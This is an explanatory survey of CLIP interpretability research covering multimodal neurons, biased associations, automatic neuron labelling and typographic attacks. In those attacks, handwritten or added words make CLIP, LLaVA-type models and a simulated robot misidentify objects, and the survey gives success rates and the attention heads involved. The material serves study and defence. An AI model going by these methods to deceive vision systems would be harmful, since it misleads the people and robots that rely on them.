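# Interpreting CLIP after the multimodal neurons paper, 2021 to 2024

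## What CLIP is and what the 2021 paper found in its neurons

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that relates pictures to text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet and the text that came with them, and announced it in January 2021. Researchers use it to classify images and as the visual part of larger systems. In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some neurons in CLIP respond to a concept such as Spider-Man whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The paper, published in the online journal Distill, belongs to interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute.

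### How CLIP compares images and text

CLIP has two halves. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Because the lengths match, any picture can sit beside any caption in one joint space. The measure of closeness there is cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of two vectors $u$ and $v$ and ignores their lengths:

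$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Training makes matching pairs similar and mismatched pairs dissimilar, which is what "contrastive" means. At each step the model receives a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. For image $i$, with vector $u_i$, it converts the similarities into a probability for each caption $j$:

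$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{e^{\beta\cos(u_i,v_j)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\beta\cos(u_i,v_k)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a scale factor that the model also learns. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the probability of the true caption given an image, and of the true image given a caption. The model chooses among 32,768 candidate captions, according to *CLIP*, the OpenAI post that announced it. To pick the right one, it has to recognize more than objects, because captions also mention cities, celebrities, moods and holidays, and sometimes repeat words printed in the picture.

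The same comparison can also classify images. To sort photographs into dogs and cats, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", encodes both sentences, and assigns each photograph to the more similar sentence. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to the dog sentence and 0.22 to the cat sentence. If $\beta$ is 100, the gap of 0.05 becomes odds of $e^{5}$, or about 148 to 1, in favour of the dog. This is called zero-shot classification because the user describes the classes but supplies no labelled examples. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, zero-shot CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, an established image classifier, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

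CLIP did much worse at counting objects or judging the distance to the nearest car, where OpenAI found it only slightly better than guessing. Its results also depend heavily on which descriptions it can choose from. When the classes included both race labels and offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal", CLIP put about 32.3% of images of people aged 20 or under in the offensive classes. Adding a "child" class reduced this to about 8.7%, with no change to the model.

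### Two kinds of image encoder

OpenAI built CLIP's image encoder in two ways, and the difference matters for what counts as a "neuron".

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the older design, the residual network, or ResNet. It is a convolutional network, in which each layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly it responded at each position. A ResNet also has shortcut connections, which add a block's input $x$ to the output of its layers, $F(x)$, so that the block computes $F(x)+x$. A neuron in a ResNet is one channel, and researchers can record how strongly it activates for each image. Goh and colleagues examined four CLIP models and concentrated on RN50x4, a ResNet-50 scaled up fourfold.

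Most later work on CLIP studied the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) described. The model cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a vector. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model also adds a class token, an extra position that corresponds to no part of the image and whose final value becomes the image representation. The class token receives information about the patches through attention. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from some positions to others. Between the attention layers are MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, small two-layer networks that process each position separately. A neuron in this model is usually one unit in an MLP's middle layer. The "Base" size has 12 layers, each with 12 heads (144 in total)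 and 3,072 MLP units; "Large" has 24 layers of 16 heads each.

Each attention and MLP layer in CLIP's vision transformer adds its output to its input, so researchers could later write the image representation as a sum of parts. OpenAI adopted the design because it was about three times as compute-efficient as a standard ResNet.

A component in either encoder can be active without the output depending on it. Researchers usually test for dependence with ablation. They replace the component's contribution with zero, or with its average over many images (mean-ablation), and observe how the output changes.

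### From the Halle Berry neuron to the Spider-Man neuron

Goh and colleagues compared their discovery to an earlier one in neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units in eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Some units were single cells, and others were small clusters of cells that the electrodes could not separate. One unit fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the letters of her name, but not for other people dressed as Catwoman.

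Only eight of the 132 units that responded to any picture responded selectively to both an individual and that individual's name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* later reported a larger share, using a different count. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to its written name. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that the brain keeps one cell per concept. Some of their units responded to two different people, and sessions of about half an hour could test only a tiny part of what a cell might respond to.

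CLIP's best-known multimodal neuron is the Spider-Man neuron, which Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered by looking at the images that activated it most. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to images of the word "spider". A face-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an earlier image classifier, responds to photographed faces but hardly to drawn ones or to text. The Spider-Man neuron is multimodal only in a narrow sense, because it is in the image encoder, which takes only pixels as input, including when the image shows the word "spider".

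### How the team read the neurons

Goh and colleagues relied mainly on four methods. The first, feature visualization, starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to activate one neuron as strongly as possible. The result is a synthetic picture of what the neuron responds to. The picture tends to be muddled when a neuron responds to several kinds of input, so the team devised a second version that steers it toward a theme such as faces, logos or text. They also collected the real images that activated each neuron most, and rendered English words as images to find which words activated it most.

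These three methods mostly show what activates a neuron most strongly, while the fourth covers its whole range of activations. The team divided that range into bands and drew a fixed number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for the resulting plots.

The team labelled about 650 images for the Donald Trump neuron. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and images of Martin Luther King Jr. and of rainbow flags pushed its activation below zero. A very high activation is therefore good evidence that an image relates to Trump. How many pictures of Trump fail to activate the neuron is still unclear, because they would be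 rare among the huge number of images with activations near zero. The team partly addressed this by searching for photographs of named people speaking at a microphone and measuring the neuron's response to each person.

A neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations, which are far more common, mostly tracked the ethnicity of people in the picture. Someone who looked only at the top images would have called it a neuron for national symbols and missed most of what activates it.

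### What the neurons respond to

The team grouped neurons by hand into families, including people, regions, emotions, religions, art styles, brands, holidays, fictional universes, colours and counts. Some region neurons cover a hemisphere and others only part of a country, and many activate for the corresponding area of an unlabelled world map. About 4% of neurons are regional under a fairly conservative definition, and up to 8% are under a looser one.

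These families are selected examples, so they don't show how typical such neurons are. To find out, the team classified a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer.

| Judgement | Share of the 50 neurons |
|---|---|
| Interpretable | 76% (95% interval 64–88%) |
| Polysemantic, with interpretable facets | 18% |
| Not yet interpretable | 6% |

Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. In CLIP, these concepts often share a superficial link, as in a neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The 76% figure is encouraging, but its interval accounts only for the small sample, and not for uncertainty in the researchers' own judgements of whether a neuron made sense. The figure also covers only the layer nearest the output.

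Nor does a readable neuron stand for everything the model can distinguish. Goh and colleagues stress that most people whom CLIP can recognize have no neuron of their own, and that a combination of neurons represents them. Emotions work similarly. To trace them, the team used a simplified formula for how an image and a text produce a score,

$$\text{score}=\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

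where $x_{\text{img}}$ holds the activations of the image encoder's penultimate layer, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text representation and $W$ is a matrix of weights. With the text fixed, $Wx_{\text{text}}$ gives the weight of each image neuron for that text. For "I feel bored" the main neurons were those for relaxation and grumpiness, and surprise came out as celebration plus shock. Since the formula is an approximation, the team also raised the top neuron's activation artificially on a blank image and confirmed that the score for the emotion word rose.

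The team could not trace some concepts to single neurons or to simple combinations of them. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. The team found no San Francisco neuron, and the concept did not break down into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons, or in some more complicated shape.

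### Associations with religion and ethnicity

Some neurons linked concepts in ways the team found troubling. One responded to images of the words "Terrorism" and "Attack" and to "Islam" and "Muslim". Another, which represented illegal immigration, responded to Latin America. OpenAI also reported a neuron that activated for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

Goh and colleagues checked whether the first association depended on a single neuron by comparing the whole layer's activations for images of words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 English words. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", higher than with any other word that did not contain "terror". In the emotion analysis, a neuron for overweight people contributed to "confident" and one for Asian culture to "pressured".

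The associations therefore exist in the representation, but their presence doesn't establish how much harm they do in use. The authors say that a neuron for a sensitive topic need not make a model prejudiced. A neuron for toxic content, for example, could help match a hateful image with a caption that rebuts it. OpenAI still expected the biases to remain in both zero-shot use and after further training.

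### What inspection by hand left undone

The last convolutional layer of RN50x4 alone has about 2,560 neurons. OpenAI published visualizations and top-activating images for every neuron in the model, but people still had to work out what each neuron meant by looking at them, and the team had done that closely for only a few. Tools that name neurons automatically, such as CLIP-Dissect, came later.

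The paper also left the neurons' effect on CLIP's output mostly unmeasured. The team did not ablate the neurons one at a time to see which answers depended on each, but the paper does have some evidence of their effect. A classifier that used an average of only three neurons per class had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is low for a classifier but high for one using so few neurons. Written labels stuck on objects could also change CLIP's answer, as the neurons' response to text had suggested.

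Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, ran ablations of this kind on a different system. They studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, connected to BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text. A single linear layer, which other researchers had trained on captioned images, converted BEIT's output for each of 196 image patches into an input vector for GPT-J. GPT-J then continued the phrase "A picture of". Neither GPT-J nor BEIT had learned from both images and text, so the translation from images to text had to happen in the linear layer or inside GPT-J.

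The linear layer did not produce anything like a description, since the words nearest to its output vectors matched the image no better than the words nearest to random vectors. The researchers then scored each MLP unit in GPT-J by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the caption's first noun with respect to that activation, which roughly estimates how much the unit contributed to the noun. They passed each unit's output weights through the model's final word-prediction step to see which words it promotes. One unit in layer 14 activated on horses in images and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". They also called such units multimodal neurons, although Goh's are in an image encoder and these are in a language model, where they turn visual input into words.

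Ablating the 6,400 highest-scoring units, about 1.4% of the total, cut the probability of the original noun by 80% on average. Ablating as many random units from the same layers barely changed it. Ablating the top 50 units changed the caption "a man surfing on a wave" to "a man in a kayak on a lake", and for another image, ablating 100 changed "a dog with a cat" to "a lion and a zebra". Part of this effect is expected, because the researchers chose the units by their estimated contribution to that noun, and 6,400 units is far more than one neuron per concept. Still, the random control shows that ablating just any 6,400 units from those layers would not have the same effect.

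Schwettmann and colleagues tested one model and asked whether similar units would appear in other designs. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes units that activate only on images, units that activate only on text, and units that respond to the same concept in both.

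## Written words that override the picture

If one neuron responds both to an object and to its written name, writing that name on a different object might change how CLIP classifies that object. Goh and colleagues tested this by putting paper labels on everyday objects. CLIP correctly classified an unlabeled Granny Smith apple. When the apple had a label reading "iPod", CLIP classified it as an iPod with near certainty, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter. OpenAI called this a typographic attack and noted that it requires only pen and paper.

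### How often the attacks work

To measure the attacks' success rate, the team digitally added a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet images. An attack succeeded if its target class became the model's top answer. Images the model had already put in that class did not count. For one photograph of a chihuahua, the model's top answer was "Chihuahua" at 17.5%. With "pizza" written over the photograph, "pizza" rose to 83.7% and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%.

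| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks reached a success rate of 97%. The team searched for words that worked, so these rates don't represent typical words. They found some by checking which neurons were sensitive to text, and others by trying short ImageNet class names. They counted an attack as a success only if the answer matched the target. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), which compared 579 attack texts, also reports a looser measure that counts any wrong answer as a success.

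The rates in the table come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that the team trained on CLIP's image representation. The probe does not use CLIP's text encoder, so the added word must change the image representation itself, and the attack does not depend on comparing the picture with a caption.

Goh and colleagues compared the errors to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate at naming the colour a word is printed in when the word names a different colour. They gave CLIP images of such words and had it complete the phrase "my favorite word, written in the color". CLIP, which unlike people can't take longer over a harder image, made errors at a very high rate.

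Written words can also make CLIP more accurate. When Stanislav Fort added the correct class name to every test image in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Fort could still make CLIP misclassify the labeled images with pixel changes too small for a person to notice, but adding a second label then restored the right answer.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah cautioned against saying that CLIP "thinks" the apple is an iPod. The test allows only one class name, so a model that represented both the apple and the note could still give only one. Shah later added that better-worded prompts greatly reduced the errors. If that is right, CLIP's representation of the labeled image still contains the object, and the error occurs when the written word affects the classification more than the object does.

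### Whether CLIP can read without confusing words and objects

Goh and colleagues attributed the attacks to multimodal neurons. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so dollar signs drawn over a dog activate it, and CLIP labels the image "piggy bank". The account fits the examples, but the team did not test it by ablating the neuron. CLIP might also represent a word's spelling separately from its meaning, and the spelling alone might produce some of the errors, though it could not produce all of them, since "trash" and "waste container" are not spelled alike.

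Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found evidence of both kinds of representation. They rendered each class name as a picture of the word, then used the image encoder alone to match photographs to these pictures. It chose the right word for 15.58% of photographs in Places365, which has 365 types of scene, and for 10.58% of ImageNet photographs. Guessing would succeed less than 0.3% of the time. Ordinary zero-shot classification, which uses the text encoder, scored 37.25% and 56.72% on the same sets. The image encoder places the written word "playground" near photographs of playgrounds, but the link is much weaker than the one between photographs and captions.

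They then rendered 20,000 English words and 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters as images, and had CLIP match each image to the same string given to the text encoder. CLIP picked the right string out of 20,000 for 76.38% of the real words and 61.77% of the nonsense strings. Nonsense strings don't name objects, so CLIP can't match them through neurons shared between words and objects, and must have some representation of the letters themselves. The higher score for real words suggests that familiarity with a word also helps.

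To find out whether they could separate reading from seeing, the researchers trained two projections. A projection here is a matrix $W$ that turns CLIP's 512-number vectors into shorter ones, which CLIP then compares in the usual way:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\cos(Wu,Wv)$$

Training changed only $W$, not CLIP's own weights. The training data included ordinary photographs, their class names, pictures of words, the same words as text, and photographs with a word added. For the "forget to spell" projection, training moved a photograph closer to its class name and to its copy with a word added, and moved that copy away from the added word. For "learn to spell", training did roughly the reverse.

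Both used a penalty, $\gamma\|I-WW^{\top}\|$, which keeps the rows of $W$ close to unit length and at right angles to one another. The projection then mostly selects directions in CLIP's existing space rather than distorting it. The "forget to spell" projection classified 50.37% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly with the penalty and 12.89% without it.

The "learn to spell" projection kept 64 numbers. It matched 91.89% of pictures of real words to their text, compared with 76.27% for unmodified CLIP, but its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell to 0.19%. The "forget to spell" projection kept 256 numbers and matched only 1.39% of the pictures of words. It raised accuracy from 33.04% to 40.62% on ImageNet photographs with an added word.

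The researchers also collected 180 photographs of 20 objects with handwritten labels, each bearing one of eight misleading words. Unmodified CLIP identified the object in 49.4% of the photographs, and the "forget to spell" projection identified it in 77.2%. The improvement carried over to handwriting even though the projection was trained only on digitally rendered words.

The separation is somewhat less clean than Materzyńska and colleagues describe. On ImageNet photographs without added words, "forget to spell" lowered accuracy from 56.72% to 50.37%, so some of the directions it removed had helped CLIP recognize objects. Still, learning from images and text together does not make the confusion unavoidable, because CLIP represents much of the text it reads in directions that a user can remove.

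### How the word reaches the class token

The projections act on the finished image representation, so they don't show how the word got into it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the word's path through vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models of several sizes. They wrote a wrong class name at a random place on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word.

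The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in every model. Attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP layers tended to lower it. The class token therefore contains information about both the object and the word, as Shah had suspected, and attention heads probably add the information about the word.

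To find the heads responsible, the researchers took 10,000 photographs with little text in them and added words along the bottom edge. Because they knew which patches contained text, they could calculate how much of each head's attention went there. For head $h$, let $A_{h,t}(x)$ be the attention that the class token gives to patch $t$ of image $x$. The score is

$$T_h=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{h,t}(x)}$$

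In the Base model, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe began to improve sharply only after the layers that contain these heads.

Hufe and colleagues then ablated heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. They removed only what each head adds to the class token, and measured accuracy on images with and without misleading words. If accuracy on the images with misleading words did not improve, they restored the head and tried the next one. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

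This procedure removed 8 of the 144 heads in the Base model and at most 10.1% of the heads in any model. Accuracy under attack on ImageNet-100 rose by 16.74 to 22.06 points, depending on the model. The largest gain, from 46.70% to 68.76%, was in the ViT-G model. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images fell by at most 0.66 points, and in the Base model it rose slightly.

The researchers also varied the heads' influence without removing them. A head can direct the class token's attention to image patches or back to the class token itself, in which case it brings in little from the image. Forcing more attention back to the class token weakened the attacks, and forcing more onto the patches strengthened them. In the Base model, the highest-scoring head attended more to the patches without intervention when an image contained text. It did the same for some ordinary ImageNet images, many of which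 had watermarks or copyright tags.

This is stronger causal evidence than the 2021 paper had, because changing the heads changes the answer. It does not rule out a role for multimodal neurons, since the heads could pass the word to the class token and neurons in later layers could then connect it with the object it names.

### Comparing the defences

The earliest of three later defences retrains the model. PAINT, which Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, fine-tunes CLIP on a new task and then takes a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights:

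$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

The user chooses $\alpha$ to keep most of what each version of the model does well. To counter typographic attacks, the model learns to name the object in fine-tuning images that carry misleading words.

Azuma and Matsui's *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) leaves both encoders unchanged. It learns a single artificial token and places it before the class name in each description. Average accuracy under attack rose from 34.59% to 44.20% on images with digitally added words, and from 46.82% to 64.52% on photographs of real labels. On ordinary images, it fell from 61.55% to 60.91%. This result also supports Shah's view, because changing only the descriptions recovers the object in many images, so the unchanged image vector must still contain it.

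Dyslexify, the ablation method, needs neither fine-tuning nor a learned token. Hufe and colleagues compared it with Defense-Prefix on three sets of photographs with handwritten labels, using OpenCLIP's ViT-L.

| Photographs | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (1,000 images) | 54.40% | 62.20% | 71.00% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues (180 images) | 50.56% | 82.78% | 60.56% |
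| PAINT (110 images) | 61.81% | 71.82% | 76.36% |

Dyslexify did better on two sets, but Defense-Prefix was ahead by 22 points on the set of 180 photographs. That set has only eight attack words, so a method that happens to handle those words well can gain a lot. RTA-100 has 100 attack words, so it is probably the better guide to which defence generalizes.

A simpler method did better than Dyslexify on digitally added words. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each image and blurred any text it found. With ViT-G, accuracy under attack was 79.56% with blurring and 68.76% with Dyslexify, and blurring had almost no effect on ordinary images. Blurring adds a step for every image, while ablation is a one-time change to the model. They compared the two methods only on printed fonts, which a detector may find more easily than handwriting.

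Both methods are unsuitable when the text matters. On a test of reading cropped words, Dyslexify lowered accuracy by roughly 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the number of candidate words.

The researchers also tried the attack on WhyLesionCLIP, a model for classifying photographs of skin lesions. On one melanoma test set, misleading words reduced accuracy from 84.10% to 62.10%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.40%. On HAM10k, a set with seven diagnoses, the attack reduced accuracy from 35.66% to 19.48%, and Dyslexify raised it only to 24.42%. Specialized training therefore did not remove the weakness, although a misleading note on a medical image may be an unlikely attack.

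### Models that answer in text, and a robot

Many large vision-language models use CLIP or a similar encoder to process images. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models are vulnerable too. They photographed objects beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, producing 1,162 images with 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words. They made one clean copy of each photograph by covering the writing with the colour of the note, and another copy with the word typed back in.

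The test for CLIP and similar encoders was whether the image was closer to the object's name or to the attack word. Accuracy across 99 such models fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwritten words and 36 with typed ones. OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, a large CLIP model, fell from 99.22% to 33.85%, which means it matched the image to the attack word more often than to the object's name. Performance also got worse as the notes took up more of the image.

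Scores under attack varied widely with the training data, from 68.39% to 91.82% for versions of ViT-B-16. A version trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.72%, but one trained on a subset of that collection filtered by CLIP similarity scores got 71.15%. This may be because CLIP gives high scores to images with their captions printed in them, so the filter keeps more of these. Materzyńska and colleagues had already suggested that CLIP's confusion comes from photographs of products and signs, where the name often appears on the thing itself.

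Westerhoff and colleagues asked models that answer in text what the image depicted, and offered the object and the attack word as choices. LLaVA is an open model that connects a CLIP encoder to a language model. The versions they tested are useful to compare because they all use the same encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336.

| Model | Clean note | Handwritten attack word |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14-336 alone | 99.22% | 33.85% |
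| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.88% | 58.00% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

The largest LLaVA model usually answered correctly even though its encoder, used alone, usually favoured the word. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information for a more capable language model to identify the object. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were much less vulnerable than the smaller LLaVA models, but they date from 2024 and 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may score differently.

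Dyslexify may not protect systems like LLaVA. It stops certain heads from writing to the class token, which is enough for zero-shot classification because CLIP uses only that token's final value. But LLaVA also passes the vectors for individual image patches to its language model. The ablation leaves those vectors unchanged, so they can still carry the written word to the language model. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit and did not test Dyslexify on LLaVA.

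A wrong label can have physical consequences when a robot acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) simulated a household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and carry it elsewhere. They placed stickers with the requested object's name around the rooms. The robot's standard object detector does not respond to written words, so they added a CLIP encoder that could overrule the detector when CLIP's similarity score was high enough. Their results apply to robots that rely on CLIP in this way.

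Even without stickers, the robot completed only a small fraction of the 1,199 tasks. Iranmanesh and Liu limited their analysis to 59 tasks in which they could attribute a failure to the attack. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of these. The robot stored CLIP's label in a three-dimensional map of the home and kept using the label after the sticker was out of view. In some runs, it then picked up and delivered the wrong object.

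## Naming neurons with CLIP-Dissect

CLIP can also help researchers interpret other networks. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used it to name neurons automatically, mainly in two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Oikarinen and Weng wanted to automate the kind of description that Goh and colleagues had produced by hand.

### Two earlier approaches

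Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on Broden, a collection of images whose pixels people had labelled with concepts. For each neuron, the method marks the image regions $M$ where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5%. It then compares them with the regions $L$ that people labelled with a given concept:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

Network Dissection scores how well a neuron matches a concept by "intersection over union", the area shared by the neuron's active region and the concept's labelled region, divided by the area that either covers. A neuron can receive a concept's name if the score is above 0.04. The method can't name anything missing from its labelled dataset, Broden, and adding a concept means labelling more pixels.

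MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022) writes free-form descriptions instead of choosing from a fixed list. Its developers collected crowd workers' descriptions of what most activated each of 20,000 neurons, then trained a captioning model on them. MILAN's descriptions can be poor for networks unlike those in the training data. They can also be too general, as when it described a neuron for buses as "vehicles".

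The user gives CLIP-Dissect a set of unlabelled "probing" images and a list of concepts, such as the 20,000 most common English words. The method doesn't need pixel labels or human descriptions.

### From activations to a name

The method has three steps:

1. CLIP encodes every probing image and every concept, and scores each image against each concept.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the user records how strongly the neuron activates on each. For a channel in a ResNet, this is the average over all positions.
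3. The neuron gets the concept whose CLIP scores best match its activations.

The result depends heavily on how the third step measures a match. Cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. Weighted pointwise mutual information, or WPMI, uses only the set $B$ of images that activate the neuron most:

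$$\text{score}(t)=\log p(t\mid B)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

For each image in $B$, CLIP assigns a probability to every listed concept, and $p(t\mid B)$ is the product of the probabilities for concept $t$ across these images. The base rate $p(t)$ is the average of this product over all neurons in the layer. Subtracting it penalizes concepts that would fit almost any neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

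Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $B$ has two images. CLIP gives "heron" a probability of 0.3 on each, and its base rate is 0.001. It gives "bird" 0.5 on each, with a base rate of 0.10. Using natural logarithms,

$$\text{heron: } 2\ln 0.3-0.6\ln 0.001\approx-2.408+4.145\approx1.74$$

$$\text{bird: } 2\ln 0.5-0.6\ln 0.10\approx-1.386+1.382\approx0.00$$

"Bird" fits the two images better, and would win without the penalty. "Heron" wins because it is so much rarer elsewhere.

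WPMI requires a fixed size for $B$, and Oikarinen and Weng used 28 images. The right number probably varies from neuron to neuron, so they also developed SoftWPMI, which gives each image a probability $w(x)$ of belonging to $B$. Each image then contributes the factor

$$1+w(x)\,\bigl(p(t\mid x)-1\bigr)$$

in place of $p(t\mid x)$. An image with $w=0$ contributes 1 and has no effect, while an image with $w=1$ counts in full. In the experiments, $w$ fell from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and was zero for the rest. These weights are nearly equal, but they limit the damage from a single mismatched image. The factor can't fall below $1-w$, which is 0.002 for the top image and 0.03 for the hundredth. Under plain WPMI, one image to which CLIP gives a probability near zero can rule out an otherwise good label.

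### Neurons with a known answer

Each neuron in a classifier's final layer stands for one class, so its correct name is known. Oikarinen and Weng used the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the concept list and counted how many of ResNet-50's final-layer neurons CLIP-Dissect labeled with exactly the right name. They also tried "rank reorder", which compares CLIP's ranking of the images with the neuron's.

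| Matching function | ImageNet probing images | Broden | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15.9% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 57.5% | 36.3% |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 47.1% | 23.8% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 70.5% | 46.2% |

The 95.0% was measured under favourable conditions. The list contained every correct answer, the probing images included every class, and the classifier had been trained so that each neuron responded to one nameable thing. None of this holds for a typical hidden neuron. The list of 20,000 English words lacked many of the exact class names, so the researchers measured how close each label was in meaning to the class name. On a scale where an exact match scores 1, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.53, Network Dissection 0.30 and MILAN 0.28.

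The CIFAR-100 column is more surprising, because that dataset contains no pictures of dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It named two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection could not do this, because a concept absent from the images has no labelled region for a neuron's activations to overlap with.

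CLIP-Dissect can identify a heron neuron even when none of the probe images contains a heron, because it compares patterns of scores across images. Some of these images look slightly more heron-like than others, and CLIP's "heron" scores and the neuron's activations tend to be higher for the same ones. A good match is evidence that a neuron responds to the concept or to something correlated with it, so the label can be wrong. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "zebra" that probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" that probably detects blue.

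### Hidden neurons

To test CLIP-Dissect's labels for hidden neurons, Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators look at the ten images that most activated each of 500 random neurons and judge whether the label fitted. With "yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average score was 0.655, which the researchers describe as a good match for 65.5% of neurons. Scores were highest in the first layer, at about 0.81, and lowest in the third block of the ResNet-18, at 0.41. The evaluators agreed on 68.4% of neurons. In a larger study, crowd workers rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 on average, against 2.61 for random words, a fairly small gap.

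Another test measured how well the labels predicted the classifier's output. For each image, the researchers found the neuron in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the predicted class, then guessed the class closest in meaning to that neuron's label. The guess matched the classifier's prediction for 10.28% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.36% with Network Dissection's and 2.31% with MILAN's. High accuracy is unlikely even with perfect labels, because the top neuron often represents something other than the class.

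CLIP-Dissect is also fast. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes, while MILAN took about 55 minutes and Network Dissection more than four hours. At that speed, labelling every neuron in a network is practical, provided the labels are accurate enough to be useful.

### What the top images leave out

SoftWPMI uses only 100 images per neuron. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero and measured how accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The 100 images with the highest activations made up 0.2% of the images and accounted for about 1.5% of a neuron's total effect. Nearly all of the effect was on the other images.

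A neuron's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. One neuron in the last block responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. A single label based on the top images leaves out the animals. Goh and colleagues had the same problem with the East Africa neuron.

The researchers' solution was to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of a few concepts $c_i$:

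$$\text{activation}(x)\approx\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

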